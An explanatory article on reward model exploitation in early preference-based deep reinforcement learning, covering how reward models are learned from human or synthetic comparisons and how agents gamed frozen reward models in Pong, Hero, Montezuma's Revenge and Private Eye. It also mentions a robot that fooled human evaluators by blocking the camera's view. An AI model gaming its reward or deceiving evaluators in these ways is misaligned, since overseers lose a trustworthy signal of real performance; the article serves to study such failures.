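# Reward model exploitation in preference-based deep reinforcement learning before language models

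## How does an agent learn from human comparisons instead of a score?

Preference-based deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act well in settings where nobody can supply a numerical score for its actions. A person watches pairs of short recordings of the network's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any behaviour, and the first network trains to maximise that score. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the method to Atari video games and simulated robots in 2017, and developers of language models later adopted its main parts.

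Reward model exploitation is behaviour that raises the reward model's output while the quality the designers care about stalls or falls. It appeared in several early experiments, most clearly when researchers stopped updating the reward model. In their papers, the researchers often call it reward hacking, a broader term that also covers exploitation of handwritten reward functions.

### Policies, rewards and returns

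Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent repeatedly observes its environment and takes an action. In Pong, it observes a few frames of the screen and moves the joystick. The policy is the rule that chooses an action based on the observation. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network trained by adjusting its weights. Researchers use "agent" and "policy" almost interchangeably, according to *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to the field, but strictly the agent is the policy at work in its environment. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions. An episode is one complete run, such as a game from the start to the final win or loss.

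At each step the environment also returns a reward, a single number. In Pong it is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 the rest of the time. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Most methods discount later rewards. With the factor of 0.99 per step used in the Atari experiments, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won immediately. The training algorithm runs the policy, finds which actions came before better returns than usual, and adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely. The reward is the agent's only information about what the task is. If its sign were reversed in Pong, the same algorithm would produce a policy that loses as fast as possible.

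Training an agent on a score requires somebody to write the reward function down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, but it is far from clear which one, and a rough approximation may well reward behaviour that satisfies the formula and ruins the egg. Writing a reward function takes effort even for simple tasks. For OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing one to make a simulated one-legged robot do backflips. It multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a sum that included small bonuses, one of them for height. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

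When there is no reward function, a person can also demonstrate the task for the agent to copy, but only if the person can do it, and few people can control a nonhuman body with dozens of joints. A person can also rate the agent's behaviour as it happens, but deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. Comparing behaviour demands less of a person. In their survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out that a trainer who compares two stretches of behaviour can judge their outcomes directly, without having to tell whether any single action was good. Christiano and colleagues also found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, especially in the robot tasks.

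Earlier papers had used the same idea. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) had an expert rank whole demonstrations against the best one so far, and learned competent policies on two small problems from a couple of dozen rankings. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) instead compared short runs from a shared starting state, using a program as the expert. Christiano and colleagues also compared short runs but did not require a shared starting state. They replaced the simple linear models of earlier work with deep networks and hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. By their own estimate, they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group using less than ten times as much human time.

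### One turn of the loop

Training begins with an agent that moves at random, and people compare clips of its behavior. These first comparisons numbered 500 in the Atari experiments and made up a quarter of the total in the robot experiments. In Atari, the researchers trained the reward model on these comparisons for 200 passes before training the policy, because a policy that starts with random rewards from an untrained model may learn something bad and never unlearn it.

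From then on the policy plays, and the program stores its trajectories. The program cuts one- to two-second clips from them, forms about ten times as many pairs as labelers will see, and sends on the pairs for which its current reward estimate is most uncertain. A human labeler watches both clips and answers left, right, tie, or can't tell. The contractors who did the labeling worked from a description of one or two sentences, and for Atari they first had to play the game for five minutes. Their instructions told them to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they could see in it. In Pong, getting the ball past the opponent's paddle is good and letting it past one's own is bad, regardless of how the agent got into its position. Labelers took three to five seconds per answer on average, so an experiment with human labelers needed between 30 minutes and five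 hours of their time.

The program adds each answer to a database and refits the reward model to that database. Meanwhile, the policy trains as it would on a game score, except that the reward at each step comes from the reward model. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the early clips never showed. New clips show those situations, and the new answers correct the reward model's predictions for them.

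All of this runs in parallel, so the reward changes while the policy trains on it. For that reason, Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and had coped with changing rewards in earlier work. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. TRPO keeps each policy update small, which can leave too little exploration when the reward changes, so they adjusted a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions.

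Requests for human comparisons are most frequent at the start of training. In the Atari runs, their rate fell roughly in proportion to 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000), where T is the number of frames so far, so it dropped to half its initial value after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. The robot runs used the same formula with 2 million in place of 5 million. This schedule is a compromise, because the policy needs a decent reward model from the beginning but keeps reaching states where the model needs correction. To give later answers enough weight, the reward model in the Atari runs was fitted to only the latest 3,000 labels.

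### From answers to a reward

The reward model takes in an observation and an action (in Atari, just the last four frames) and outputs one number per step, the learned reward, written r̂. No labeler ever supplies such a number, so the method needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. Christiano and colleagues add up the learned reward over each clip and let the sums determine the probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

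$$\hat P[A \succ B] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{A}\hat r\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_{A}\hat r\right)+\exp\left(\sum_{B}\hat r\right)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one will beat the other.

Suppose the learned rewards add up to 1.2 over clip A and to 0.2 over clip B. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32, exp(0.2) is 1.22, and the predicted probability that the labeler prefers A is 3.32 / 4.54, or 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73.

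People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the difference between the clips is glaring. The plain formula doesn't account for this. When the sums differ by 10, it gives the contrary answer a chance of about one in 22,000, so a single slip would force a large and mistaken correction. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the labeler answers at random 10% of the time. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), the direct successor to the 2017 paper, writes the adjusted probability as 0.9P̂ + 0.05. This lowers the 0.73 in the earlier example to 0.71 and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95.

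Fitting means choosing the network's weights so that the predictions match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which adds up over all pairs in the database:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \Big(\mu(A)\log \hat P[A\succ B] + \mu(B)\log \hat P[B\succ A]\Big)$$

Here μ encodes the answer. It puts all its weight on the preferred clip, or half on each after a tie. "Can't tell" removes the pair from the data. For the two clips above, the possible answers cost the following:

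| Labeler's answer | μ(A), μ(B) | Loss, plain formula | Loss with the 10% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1, 0 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| B is better | 0, 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Tie | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Can't tell | pair dropped | none | none |

An answer that agrees with the prediction produces a small loss and slightly widens the gap between the two clips' totals. A contrary answer produces a larger loss and, with the allowance, pushes the gap the other way about two and a half times as hard. A tie pulls the totals together. Each correction applies to a clip's total, so one answer about 25 steps of Pong doesn't show which steps deserved the credit. Only many answers about different clips can show that.

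Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the zero point of the learned reward is arbitrary. Rescaling the reward doesn't change which policy is best either, but policy training is very sensitive to the size of rewards. The program therefore shifts the reward model's outputs to a mean of zero and rescales them to a constant standard deviation, which is 1 in the robot tasks and 0.05 in Atari.

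Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models. Each model trains on its own random sample from the database, drawn with replacement, with a fraction 1/e of the data (about 37%) held out for validation. If the loss on the held-out data rises above 1.5 times the training loss, the program strengthens a penalty on large weights to stop the network from memorising a few thousand answers. If it falls below 1.1 times the training loss, the program relaxes the penalty. The learned reward is the average of the three models' outputs after each is normalised separately.

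The system also uses disagreement within the ensemble as a measure of uncertainty when choosing pairs. If the three members put the probability that A wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the system sends that pair to the labeler; if all three put it at 0.6, it is unlikely to send the pair. Members trained on plenty of relevant answers should agree, so disagreement suggests a gap in the data. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data are sufficient, because three networks with the same design and overlapping data can make the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues call the selection rule crude, and when they replaced it with random choice, performance improved on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because it did no better than random choice in their runs and slowed down refitting.

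### The test beds of 2017 and 2018

The 2017 experiments used eight control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and seven Atari games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The control tasks were balancing pendulums, reaching a target with an arm, and moving simulated bodies such as Hopper, Cheetah and Ant to the right. Each environment has its own reward, such as the game score. The researchers hid this true reward from the agent and used it to evaluate the agent's performance. In some runs, a program that reads the true reward, called a synthetic oracle, answered the comparisons in place of a person.

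To hide the reward, the researchers had to change the tasks. A robot simulation normally ends when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn from such endings that falling is bad. The researchers removed the early endings and replaced them with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the comparisons. In Atari they painted over the score and withheld the signals for a lost life and the end of the game. They also deleted the robots' penalty for large torques, since a labeler cannot see torque in a video.

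With 700 human answers, the robots came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved on the true reward, although training was less stable and each human-labelled curve shows a single run. Atari was harder, even with 5,500 human answers per game. The agents learned a good deal in most games, but in Qbert the agent never got past the first level. In Enduro, a racing game, human answers worked better than the game's own score as a training signal because the labellers favoured any progress towards passing another car, while the score rewarded only completed passes, which random driving seldom manages. Each comparison used two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 steps, about half of one percent of a 50-million-step run. For all other steps, the agent trained on rewards that the reward model generalised from those clips.

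Ibarz and colleagues kept the reward model's architecture and the Bradley–Terry loss but changed most of the rest of the method. They saw two weaknesses in the 2017 version. Random exploration reaches too few situations to give the labeler useful comparisons, and comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour. Demonstrations helped with both. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game, and they first trained the policy to imitate these episodes. In some runs, the program also generated comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the early agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better. This produced 1,000 extra labels from 500 initial pairs.

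The agent is value-based. Its network estimates the return that will follow each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small share of random moves. An additional loss pushes the estimate for the expert's action above the estimates for the alternatives by a set margin. The agent learns from the demonstrations and a store of up to a million of its own past steps. Each time the program draws a step from the store, it recomputes the reward with the current reward model.

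*Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (2018) tested agents on nine games. Six came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which had also used Space Invaders, but no demonstrations were available for that game. The other three were Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent that explores at random rarely scores. Each run had 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, and the reward model stayed fixed during a round and was refit after it. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over the run, while shorter schedules used as few as 1,133. A synthetic oracle provided most of the labels. The trained agents beat pure imitation of the expert in seven of the nine games and outperformed humans in Pong and Enduro.

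### Where learned and true reward can part

In both sets of experiments, the policy trains on the learned reward and the researchers evaluate it on the true one. Ibarz and colleagues count the two rewards as fully aligned if one is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. Training cannot check for this because it has no access to the true reward. It only fits the learned reward to a set of comparisons between clips.

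The reward model can differ from the true score for three reasons. First, the labeler may press the wrong key or sincerely want something other than what the score measures, and the model is fitted to the answer either way. Second, a comparison gives an order but no magnitude. As Ibarz and colleagues observe, comparing a clip worth 10 points with one worth 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. Third, the labels cover only behaviour that earlier versions of the policy produced. The reward model still outputs a number for any other behaviour, with no nearby labels to correct it.

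If the learned reward is too low for some behaviour, the policy drifts away from it and may miss a good strategy. If the learned reward is too high, the policy moves towards that behaviour and repeats it, because training favours high predicted rewards whether or not they are correct. A reward model with small errors on average may therefore have large errors on the behaviour the policy ends up with. New comparisons can reveal these errors, as long as people are still providing them.

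In exploitation, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. A poor final score alone does not prove exploitation, because the policy may have failed to find behaviour with a high learned reward, in which case both rewards stay low.

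## How could exploitation be measured if the true reward was hidden?

To recognise exploitation, a researcher needs to compare a policy's learned reward with its true reward. The true reward is unknown in the tasks the method is meant for, so Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. did most of their testing on tasks that already had a score.

### A program in the labeler's place

The synthetic oracle adds up the true reward in each of two clips and picks the one with the higher total, or returns a tie if the totals are equal. The true reward is the points scored in Atari and a formula over positions, distances and velocities in the robot tasks. The agent does not receive this reward. It trains on the output of a reward model fitted only to answers of "left", "right" and "tie". The 6,800 answers in the full 2018 schedule contain less than 11,000 bits, or about 1.3 kilobytes.

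The experimenters then used the true reward again to grade the policy. Christiano and colleagues also trained a separate agent directly on that reward, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm, to see how well the algorithm performed when the reward was not hidden.

An oracle answers immediately and costs almost nothing, so the researchers could repeat their runs. Each oracle curve in the 2017 paper averages five runs for the robots and three for Atari. An oracle also makes a low score easier to diagnose. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a low score under human labels: the reward model may fit the labels poorly, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, the labeler may make mistakes, or the labeler may want something other than what the game's score measures. An oracle that labels from the score rules out the last two.

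### Keeping the score hidden

Measuring exploitation this way requires that the agent and the reward model have no other access to the score, but Atari games show it on the screen. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models directly on the true reward, without comparisons, and then blurred one region of the image at a time to see which regions changed the prediction. The ball mattered most in Breakout, and the score display mattered most in Seaquest, a submarine game. Seaquest updates its display in the same step as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting that the digits have changed, without recognizing them. Breakout updates its display one step later, too late to help predict the reward. Removing the score left the Breakout model's output unchanged but made the Seaquest model's output very noisy.

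Christiano and colleagues painted over the score in all their games, as well as the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. The covering has to be exact. Ibarz and colleagues found by accident that a small misalignment between the blanked area in the demonstrations and in the agent's own frames cut scores to zero in the games where the agent relied most on demonstrations.

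When an episode ends can also reveal information about the true reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that an artificial reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in Breakout, because a player who survives keeps breaking bricks. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward-learning algorithms, isolates the effect in an environment with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out or move to the third and end the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that happens to assign negative rewards everywhere does well on the second version and badly on the first, whatever it has learned about the task.

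Variable episode lengths are especially problematic when the reward is learned from comparisons. Adding a constant c to the learned reward at every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it adds c × T to the total undiscounted reward of an episode of T steps. An arbitrary constant could then determine whether the agent tries to prolong the episode or end it.

Withholding the end-of-game signals in Atari prevented this. The game still restarted after the last life, but the learning algorithm treated all play as one continuous episode. In every game except Pong, the oracle counted a penalty where the episode would have ended, and the agent could learn of that penalty only through the comparisons. The oracle's answers therefore depended on a reward slightly different from the game score, and the difference mattered in Seaquest.

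### Scores with synthetic labels

Christiano and colleagues gave the robot agents 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels per task. With 700, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. With 1,400, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave positive values to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. A learned reward can therefore differ from the true one and still train agents better.

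Atari needed more labels and gave more uneven results. The table shows approximate scores that Ibarz and colleagues later presented for agents trained with synthetic labels and no demonstrations. The 2017 agent used a policy-gradient algorithm, and the 2018 agent used a value-based one.

| Game | 2017 agent, 3,300 labels | 2017 agent, 5,500 labels | 2018 agent, 3,400 labels | 2018 agent, 6,800 labels |
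|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In the 2017 runs, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong with 3,300 labels. On Qbert and Seaquest it eventually came close but learned more slowly. It never caught up on Breakout or Space Invaders, although it often cleared the first level of Space Invaders. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a post about the same work, lists Qbert and Breakout as games where the method did not work at all, but that is too harsh for the Qbert runs with synthetic labels.

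More labels did not always help. The 2018 agent scored lower in BeamRider and Qbert with 6,800 labels than with 3,400. The choice of learning algorithm often made a larger difference. In Enduro, the 2017 agent scored zero and the 2018 agent scored 1,600, though both used the same reward network and loss. The 2017 agent's policy-gradient algorithm struggles in Enduro even on the true reward, so its zero probably reflects poor exploration more than a bad reward model. However, each agent produces the clips that train its own reward model, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the algorithm.

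### A bad reward or a weak agent?

A policy's final score alone can't show whether the reward model or the learning algorithm was at fault. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes how judging a reward model by the policy trained on it can mislead. A good model looks bad if the learning algorithm fails to optimise it, and a bad model can look good. For example, a user might prefer state A to B and B to C, while the model has learned to rank them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, so the error shows only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C, the worst state.

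Ibarz and colleagues examined the reward model itself, starting with its training loss, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels were ties. The loss on a tie is at least log 2, or 0.693, whatever the model predicts. If half the labels are ties, the average loss cannot fall below 0.35, so a loss of 0.4 would be excellent there but poor in a game without ties. The models for BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fitted well relative to their lower bounds. Those for Hero, Qbert and Seaquest had losses 50% to 100% above the bound, and Enduro's loss was more than four times its bound.

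Yet the Enduro agent played well. Enduro awards points continuously, in proportion to speed, so two nearly identical clips may differ by one point, and the oracle prefers the higher-scoring one. The reward model learned the events that matter, such as crashes, but not these tiny differences, and its output correlated highly with the score.

The second check compares the true and learned rewards directly. Ibarz and colleagues froze a policy and a reward model from a successful full-schedule run and let the policy play. They cut the play into sequences, added up each reward over each sequence, and plotted one sum against the other. If the two rewards are fully aligned, all the points lie on a straight line. They used sequences of 25 steps (the length of a clip) and 1,000 steps (a little over a minute of play).

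With synthetic labels, the learned reward aligned reasonably well with the true reward in most games, and the alignment was better over 1,000 steps than over 25. Timing errors explain at least part of the difference. If the model gives reward for a point half a second early, a short window may contain the learned reward and miss the true one, while a long window will usually contain both. These errors still matter, because when the researchers trained new agents on fixed reward models, they found that agents could exploit badly timed rewards in some games.

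From these plots, Ibarz and colleagues concluded that, under synthetic labels, a poorly fitted reward model was not the main cause of low scores in most games. That conclusion applies to the behaviour in the plots. They chose the most successful synthetic run for each game, and all the points came from a policy trained together with the reward model, so the plots do not show how the model scores behaviour that this policy never produced.

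Gleave and colleagues reduced the comparison to a single number, the EPIC distance, which can be computed without training a policy. The method first removes differences between two reward functions that can't affect which policy is best, such as a constant shift. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a broad set of transitions (single steps from one state to the next) and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one, provided that the set of transitions covers what the optimal policies do. A simpler baseline, inspired by earlier scatterplots of returns, depended much more on the choice of transitions.

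EPIC may also evaluate a reward model on transitions that are physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes a variant restricted to approximately possible transitions, which keeps the test closer to the model's training data. Both measures need a true reward to compare with. Where none exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest using a reward model trained on a large set of human data. Language-model researchers later made large reward models their usual standard of comparison.

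### Order without size

The oracle compares clips by their true scores, but its label records only which clip scored higher, so 10 against 11 gives the same label as 10 against 100. Ibarz and colleagues note that the reward model can learn the difference only if it happens to receive pairs that link 10 and 100 through intermediate rewards. If a clip worth 50 beats the one worth 10 and loses to the one worth 100, the model has to fit two gaps between 10 and 100. Even then, it learns the number of gaps, and their sizes come largely from the network's regularisation.

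An occasionally inconsistent labeler would provide more information than the oracle, which always prefers the better clip, however small the difference in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a person prefers the better clip 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 95% of the time when they differ by 3, so the size of the gap can be estimated from how often they prefer each clip. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved more generally that, given unlimited comparisons, answers with this kind of noise determine the sizes of rewards, while noiseless answers are guaranteed to determine only their order. The advantage depends on the exact form of the noise, and real data sets rarely include the same pair often enough to measure a frequency.

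A learned reward that ranks outcomes correctly is enough when the agent can simply choose the best outcome, but not when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 10 and 100 points, and the learned reward gives them 0, 10 and 11, which keeps them in the same order. An agent choosing between a certain 10 and a coin flip between 0 and 100 should take the coin flip, which is worth 50 on average. Under the learned reward the coin flip is worth 5.5 on average, so the agent takes the certain 10.

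Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons worked worse because they leave out the size of rewards. In some runs, their oracle instead reported the total true reward of each clip, and they fitted the reward model to those totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so widely that exact totals were hard to predict. Neither method was consistently better in Atari, but they had clipped the rewards there, so the model fitted to totals effectively learned only their sign. The Atari results therefore don't show how much full information about size would help in a game where the agent must choose between large and small rewards.

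Training loss is also harder to interpret in games with rare rewards. Most pairs of random clips from Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye contain no points, so the oracle calls them ties. Ties never made up a large majority of the data in the 2017 games, and Christiano and colleagues considered them informative as long as they were not too common. The training losses in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye stayed close to their lower bounds, but this is weak evidence of a good reward model, because a model that gives every clip the same value already fits most of the data. Without demonstrations, the 2018 agent made no progress in either game.

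### The submarine that stayed down

In Seaquest the player shoots fish and enemy submarines, picks up divers, and must surface before the air runs out. The 2018 agent never learned to surface in any of the training setups, which limited its score. With demonstrations and the full set of labels, it averaged about 500 points. An agent of the same type trained on the true reward averaged 12,400, but it received a reward at every step, while labels covered less than 1% of the 2018 agent's experience. The expert's demonstrations averaged 74,374.

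Ibarz and colleagues attribute the failure partly to their own precaution of removing episode boundaries. Without them, an agent that runs out of air receives only the small penalty the oracle attaches to the end of a game, and it more than makes up for this with the extra time it spends shooting. In the real game, it stops scoring when the air runs out. Comparisons made the problem worse because they gave the order of preference but not its size, so they didn't convey how much more the agent earns by bringing a full load of divers to the surface than by shooting enemies.

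The Seaquest score is therefore not a clear case of reward model exploitation. Even a reward model that perfectly reproduced the oracle's reward, including its penalty, could have taught the agent to stay under water. Part of the error came from the handwritten penalty, which was not part of the game score used for grading.

### What an oracle cannot get wrong

Other failures can't occur with an oracle. Its preferences come from the simulator's reward, not the video, so an agent gains nothing by making a clip look better than it is. OpenAI reported a robot that fooled human evaluators this way, by placing its hand between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Unlike an oracle, people also reward promising attempts that earn no points, which sometimes helps the agent and sometimes doesn't. Later researchers deliberately added flaws to their simulated teachers to make them more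 like people, but the teachers' preferences were still based on the true reward.

How much the difference between synthetic and human labels matters depends on the task. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* compares synthetic labels with labels from a crowd of people on three simulated tasks: standing, walking and running. The synthetic labels were sometimes a good proxy, and policies could perform similarly even when the two sets of labels often disagreed. In all three tasks, the agent has little opportunity to hide its mistakes from a camera.

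## What happened when the reward model stopped being updated?

In the standard method, the reward model receives new comparisons throughout the policy's training. Two experiments that cut off these comparisons produced the clearest early examples of reward model exploitation. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected every label before the policy began learning, so none of the labels covered skilled play. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained a reward model alongside a policy through a complete, successful run, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent.

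### Labels only from the start

The 2017 experiment was an ablation, a test that removes or changes one part of a method to see how much it matters. Christiano and colleagues called this condition "no online queries". They gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, and a synthetic oracle answered them. In other ablations, they trained one reward model instead of three or removed the penalty on large weights. The robot agents got 700 labels per task. The Atari agents got 5,000 labels per game, compared with 5,500 in the other Atari ablations. Each curve averages five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games.

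Removing online queries barely changed the number of labels but greatly changed the behaviour in the clips. Normally, only the first 500 Atari labels and the first quarter of the robot labels cover an untrained policy, and the rest follow the policy as it improves. Without online queries, all the labels come from the start of training.

Christiano and colleagues publish a learning curve for each task but discuss the experiment in a single paragraph. They call the performance poor, give no scores by task, and describe the behaviour in only one game, Pong. They attribute the failure to a change in which states the policy visits. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that random play never does, so a reward model with labels only from random play captures only part of the true reward. Maximising that part can produce bizarre behaviour that scores badly on the true reward.

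In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It kept the ball in play in extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The paper doesn't trace how the labels led to this, but a likely cause is that the reward model was trained on very few clips of won points. An untrained agent loses almost every point, and the oracle ranks a clip with a lost point below a clip in which nothing happens. The reward model can therefore learn that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good. If it gives −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else, an endless rally earns 0, the most any policy can earn, and the agent has no reason to try to win.

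A reward model like that would be correct on all of its data. It would also improve the agent's play, because a random player loses by about 21 points, while an agent that rallied forever would stay at 0. So in Pong the true reward did not collapse, but it stalled well short of the roughly 20 points that the same algorithm scored when it received labels throughout the run.

The evidence that this was exploitation is also indirect. Christiano and colleagues inferred it from the behaviour in the videos and did not publish a curve of the learned reward next to the curve of the true reward, so readers can't see the two diverge during training. They say when the labels arrived but not whether the reward model kept refitting to the old ones, so it may not have been strictly frozen.

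Later summaries tend to leave out that all of this agent's labels came from the start of training. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) mentions an agent that hits the ball back and forth instead of winning the point, in the same passage as the frozen reward models of 2018. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of systems that satisfied the letter of an objective but not its purpose, describes the Pong case as a reward predictor "being fooled". Because neither mentions this, a reader could easily take the volleys for a normal result of the method.

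### A finished reward model and a new agent

In the 2018 experiment, Ibarz and colleagues selected the best-performing run for each game from those with the full schedule of 6,800 labels. They froze its reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch, with no further labels. They then compared the new agent's game score after 50 million steps with the scores from ordinary online training. The frozen models almost certainly came from runs with synthetic labels, since the human-labelled setup had only one run to choose from.

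The new agents seemed to have an easier task because they trained with a finished, fixed reward model from the first step. In online training, the policy starts with a barely trained reward model, and the reward keeps changing. If the changing reward had been holding agents back, the new agents should have scored higher.

They did not score significantly higher in any of the nine games, and in three they scored much lower. The table also gives the scores of two other kinds of agent for comparison. One trained online on a learned reward with the full schedule and automatic labels, and the other trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score.

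| Game | Learned reward, updated online | True reward | New agent on a frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 | no significant gain |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | no significant gain |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | no significant gain |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | much worse |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | much worse |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | no significant gain |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | much worse |
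| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 | no significant gain |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | no significant gain |

The last column gives the comparison in words because Ibarz and colleagues show the frozen-model scores only in a bar chart. They conclude that training the policy and the reward model together is not a problem in itself. Results from the six games without a large drop support this, since a finished reward model gave no clear advantage. Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye provide little evidence on this question, because exploitation would have hidden any advantage.

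Those are the three games where random exploration rarely scores. In Private Eye, the online agent had beaten the agent trained on the true score. The reward model's fit to the labels did not distinguish the games where performance collapsed from the others. It fitted well in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye but not in Hero, and Enduro had the worst fit but no large drop.

For the three failures, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the agent's average return during training, as measured by the frozen reward model and by the game. The agent plays better at first, then finds a loophole in the learned reward, and its game score falls sharply while its return from the reward model rises.

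These curves are stronger evidence than the Pong videos because they show the agent improving at the task the reward model defined while getting worse at the game. A low score alone could mean that the agent had failed to learn.

### What the agents did instead

Ibarz and colleagues published videos of the three agents. *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes a short description of each and credits the entries to Jan Leike, a co-author of both papers. The list comes from a collection that had around 60 entries when DeepMind (2020) presented it in a post.

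In Hero, the player explores a mine and shoots the creatures in it. The reward model rewarded shots that seemed about to hit a spider but barely missed. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to fetch a key, and the model gave the reward too early, for a move that looked like the start of grabbing the key but did not end with the agent holding it. In Private Eye, a detective game, the model rewarded actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but didn't.

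*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two of these behaviours in more detail. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge climbs to the top rung of the ladder that leads to the key and stays there indefinitely. The agent in Private Eye moves left and right below the window where the suspect is hiding, and sometimes jumps towards him and misses.

In all three games, the agent repeats the last moments before a success but stops just short of the event that scores, rather than finding an unusual situation that happens to produce a high output from the network. A person who saw one short clip might well expect the points to follow.

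### Reward at the wrong moment

Ibarz and colleagues explain the result by the imprecise timing of the learned reward, which they had found by comparing it with the true reward. Reward that comes slightly early still adds up correctly over a long stretch of play, but they argue that agents in some games can exploit the imprecision.

This error is possible because each label covers a whole clip. Suppose an agent reaches the top of the ladder and takes the key five steps later, which is a third of a second. Of all the 25-step clips that contain at least one of these moments, two thirds contain both. The oracle's answers about those clips are equally consistent with a model that rewards the ladder and one that rewards the key. Only the other third, which start or end between the two moments, can distinguish the two models. These distinguishing clips must be rare in Montezuma's Revenge, where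 most random clips contain no points.

The error does little harm to the policy that trained with the reward model. That policy climbs the ladder, takes the key and collects the learned reward for both. But a new agent can learn to collect the early reward without finishing. If the model gives 0.3 for reaching the top of the ladder and 0.7 for taking the key, an agent that does both earns about 1. With the discount factor of 0.99 that these agents used, collecting the 0.3 once every 25 steps and never taking the key is worth about 1.35. If the agent can find a position that gives 0.3 at every step, staying there is worth 30. Neither loop scores any points in the game. This example leaves out any reward after the key, so a real agent would need a somewhat better loop, but it shows how a small misplaced reward can outweigh a large correct one if the agent can repeat it.

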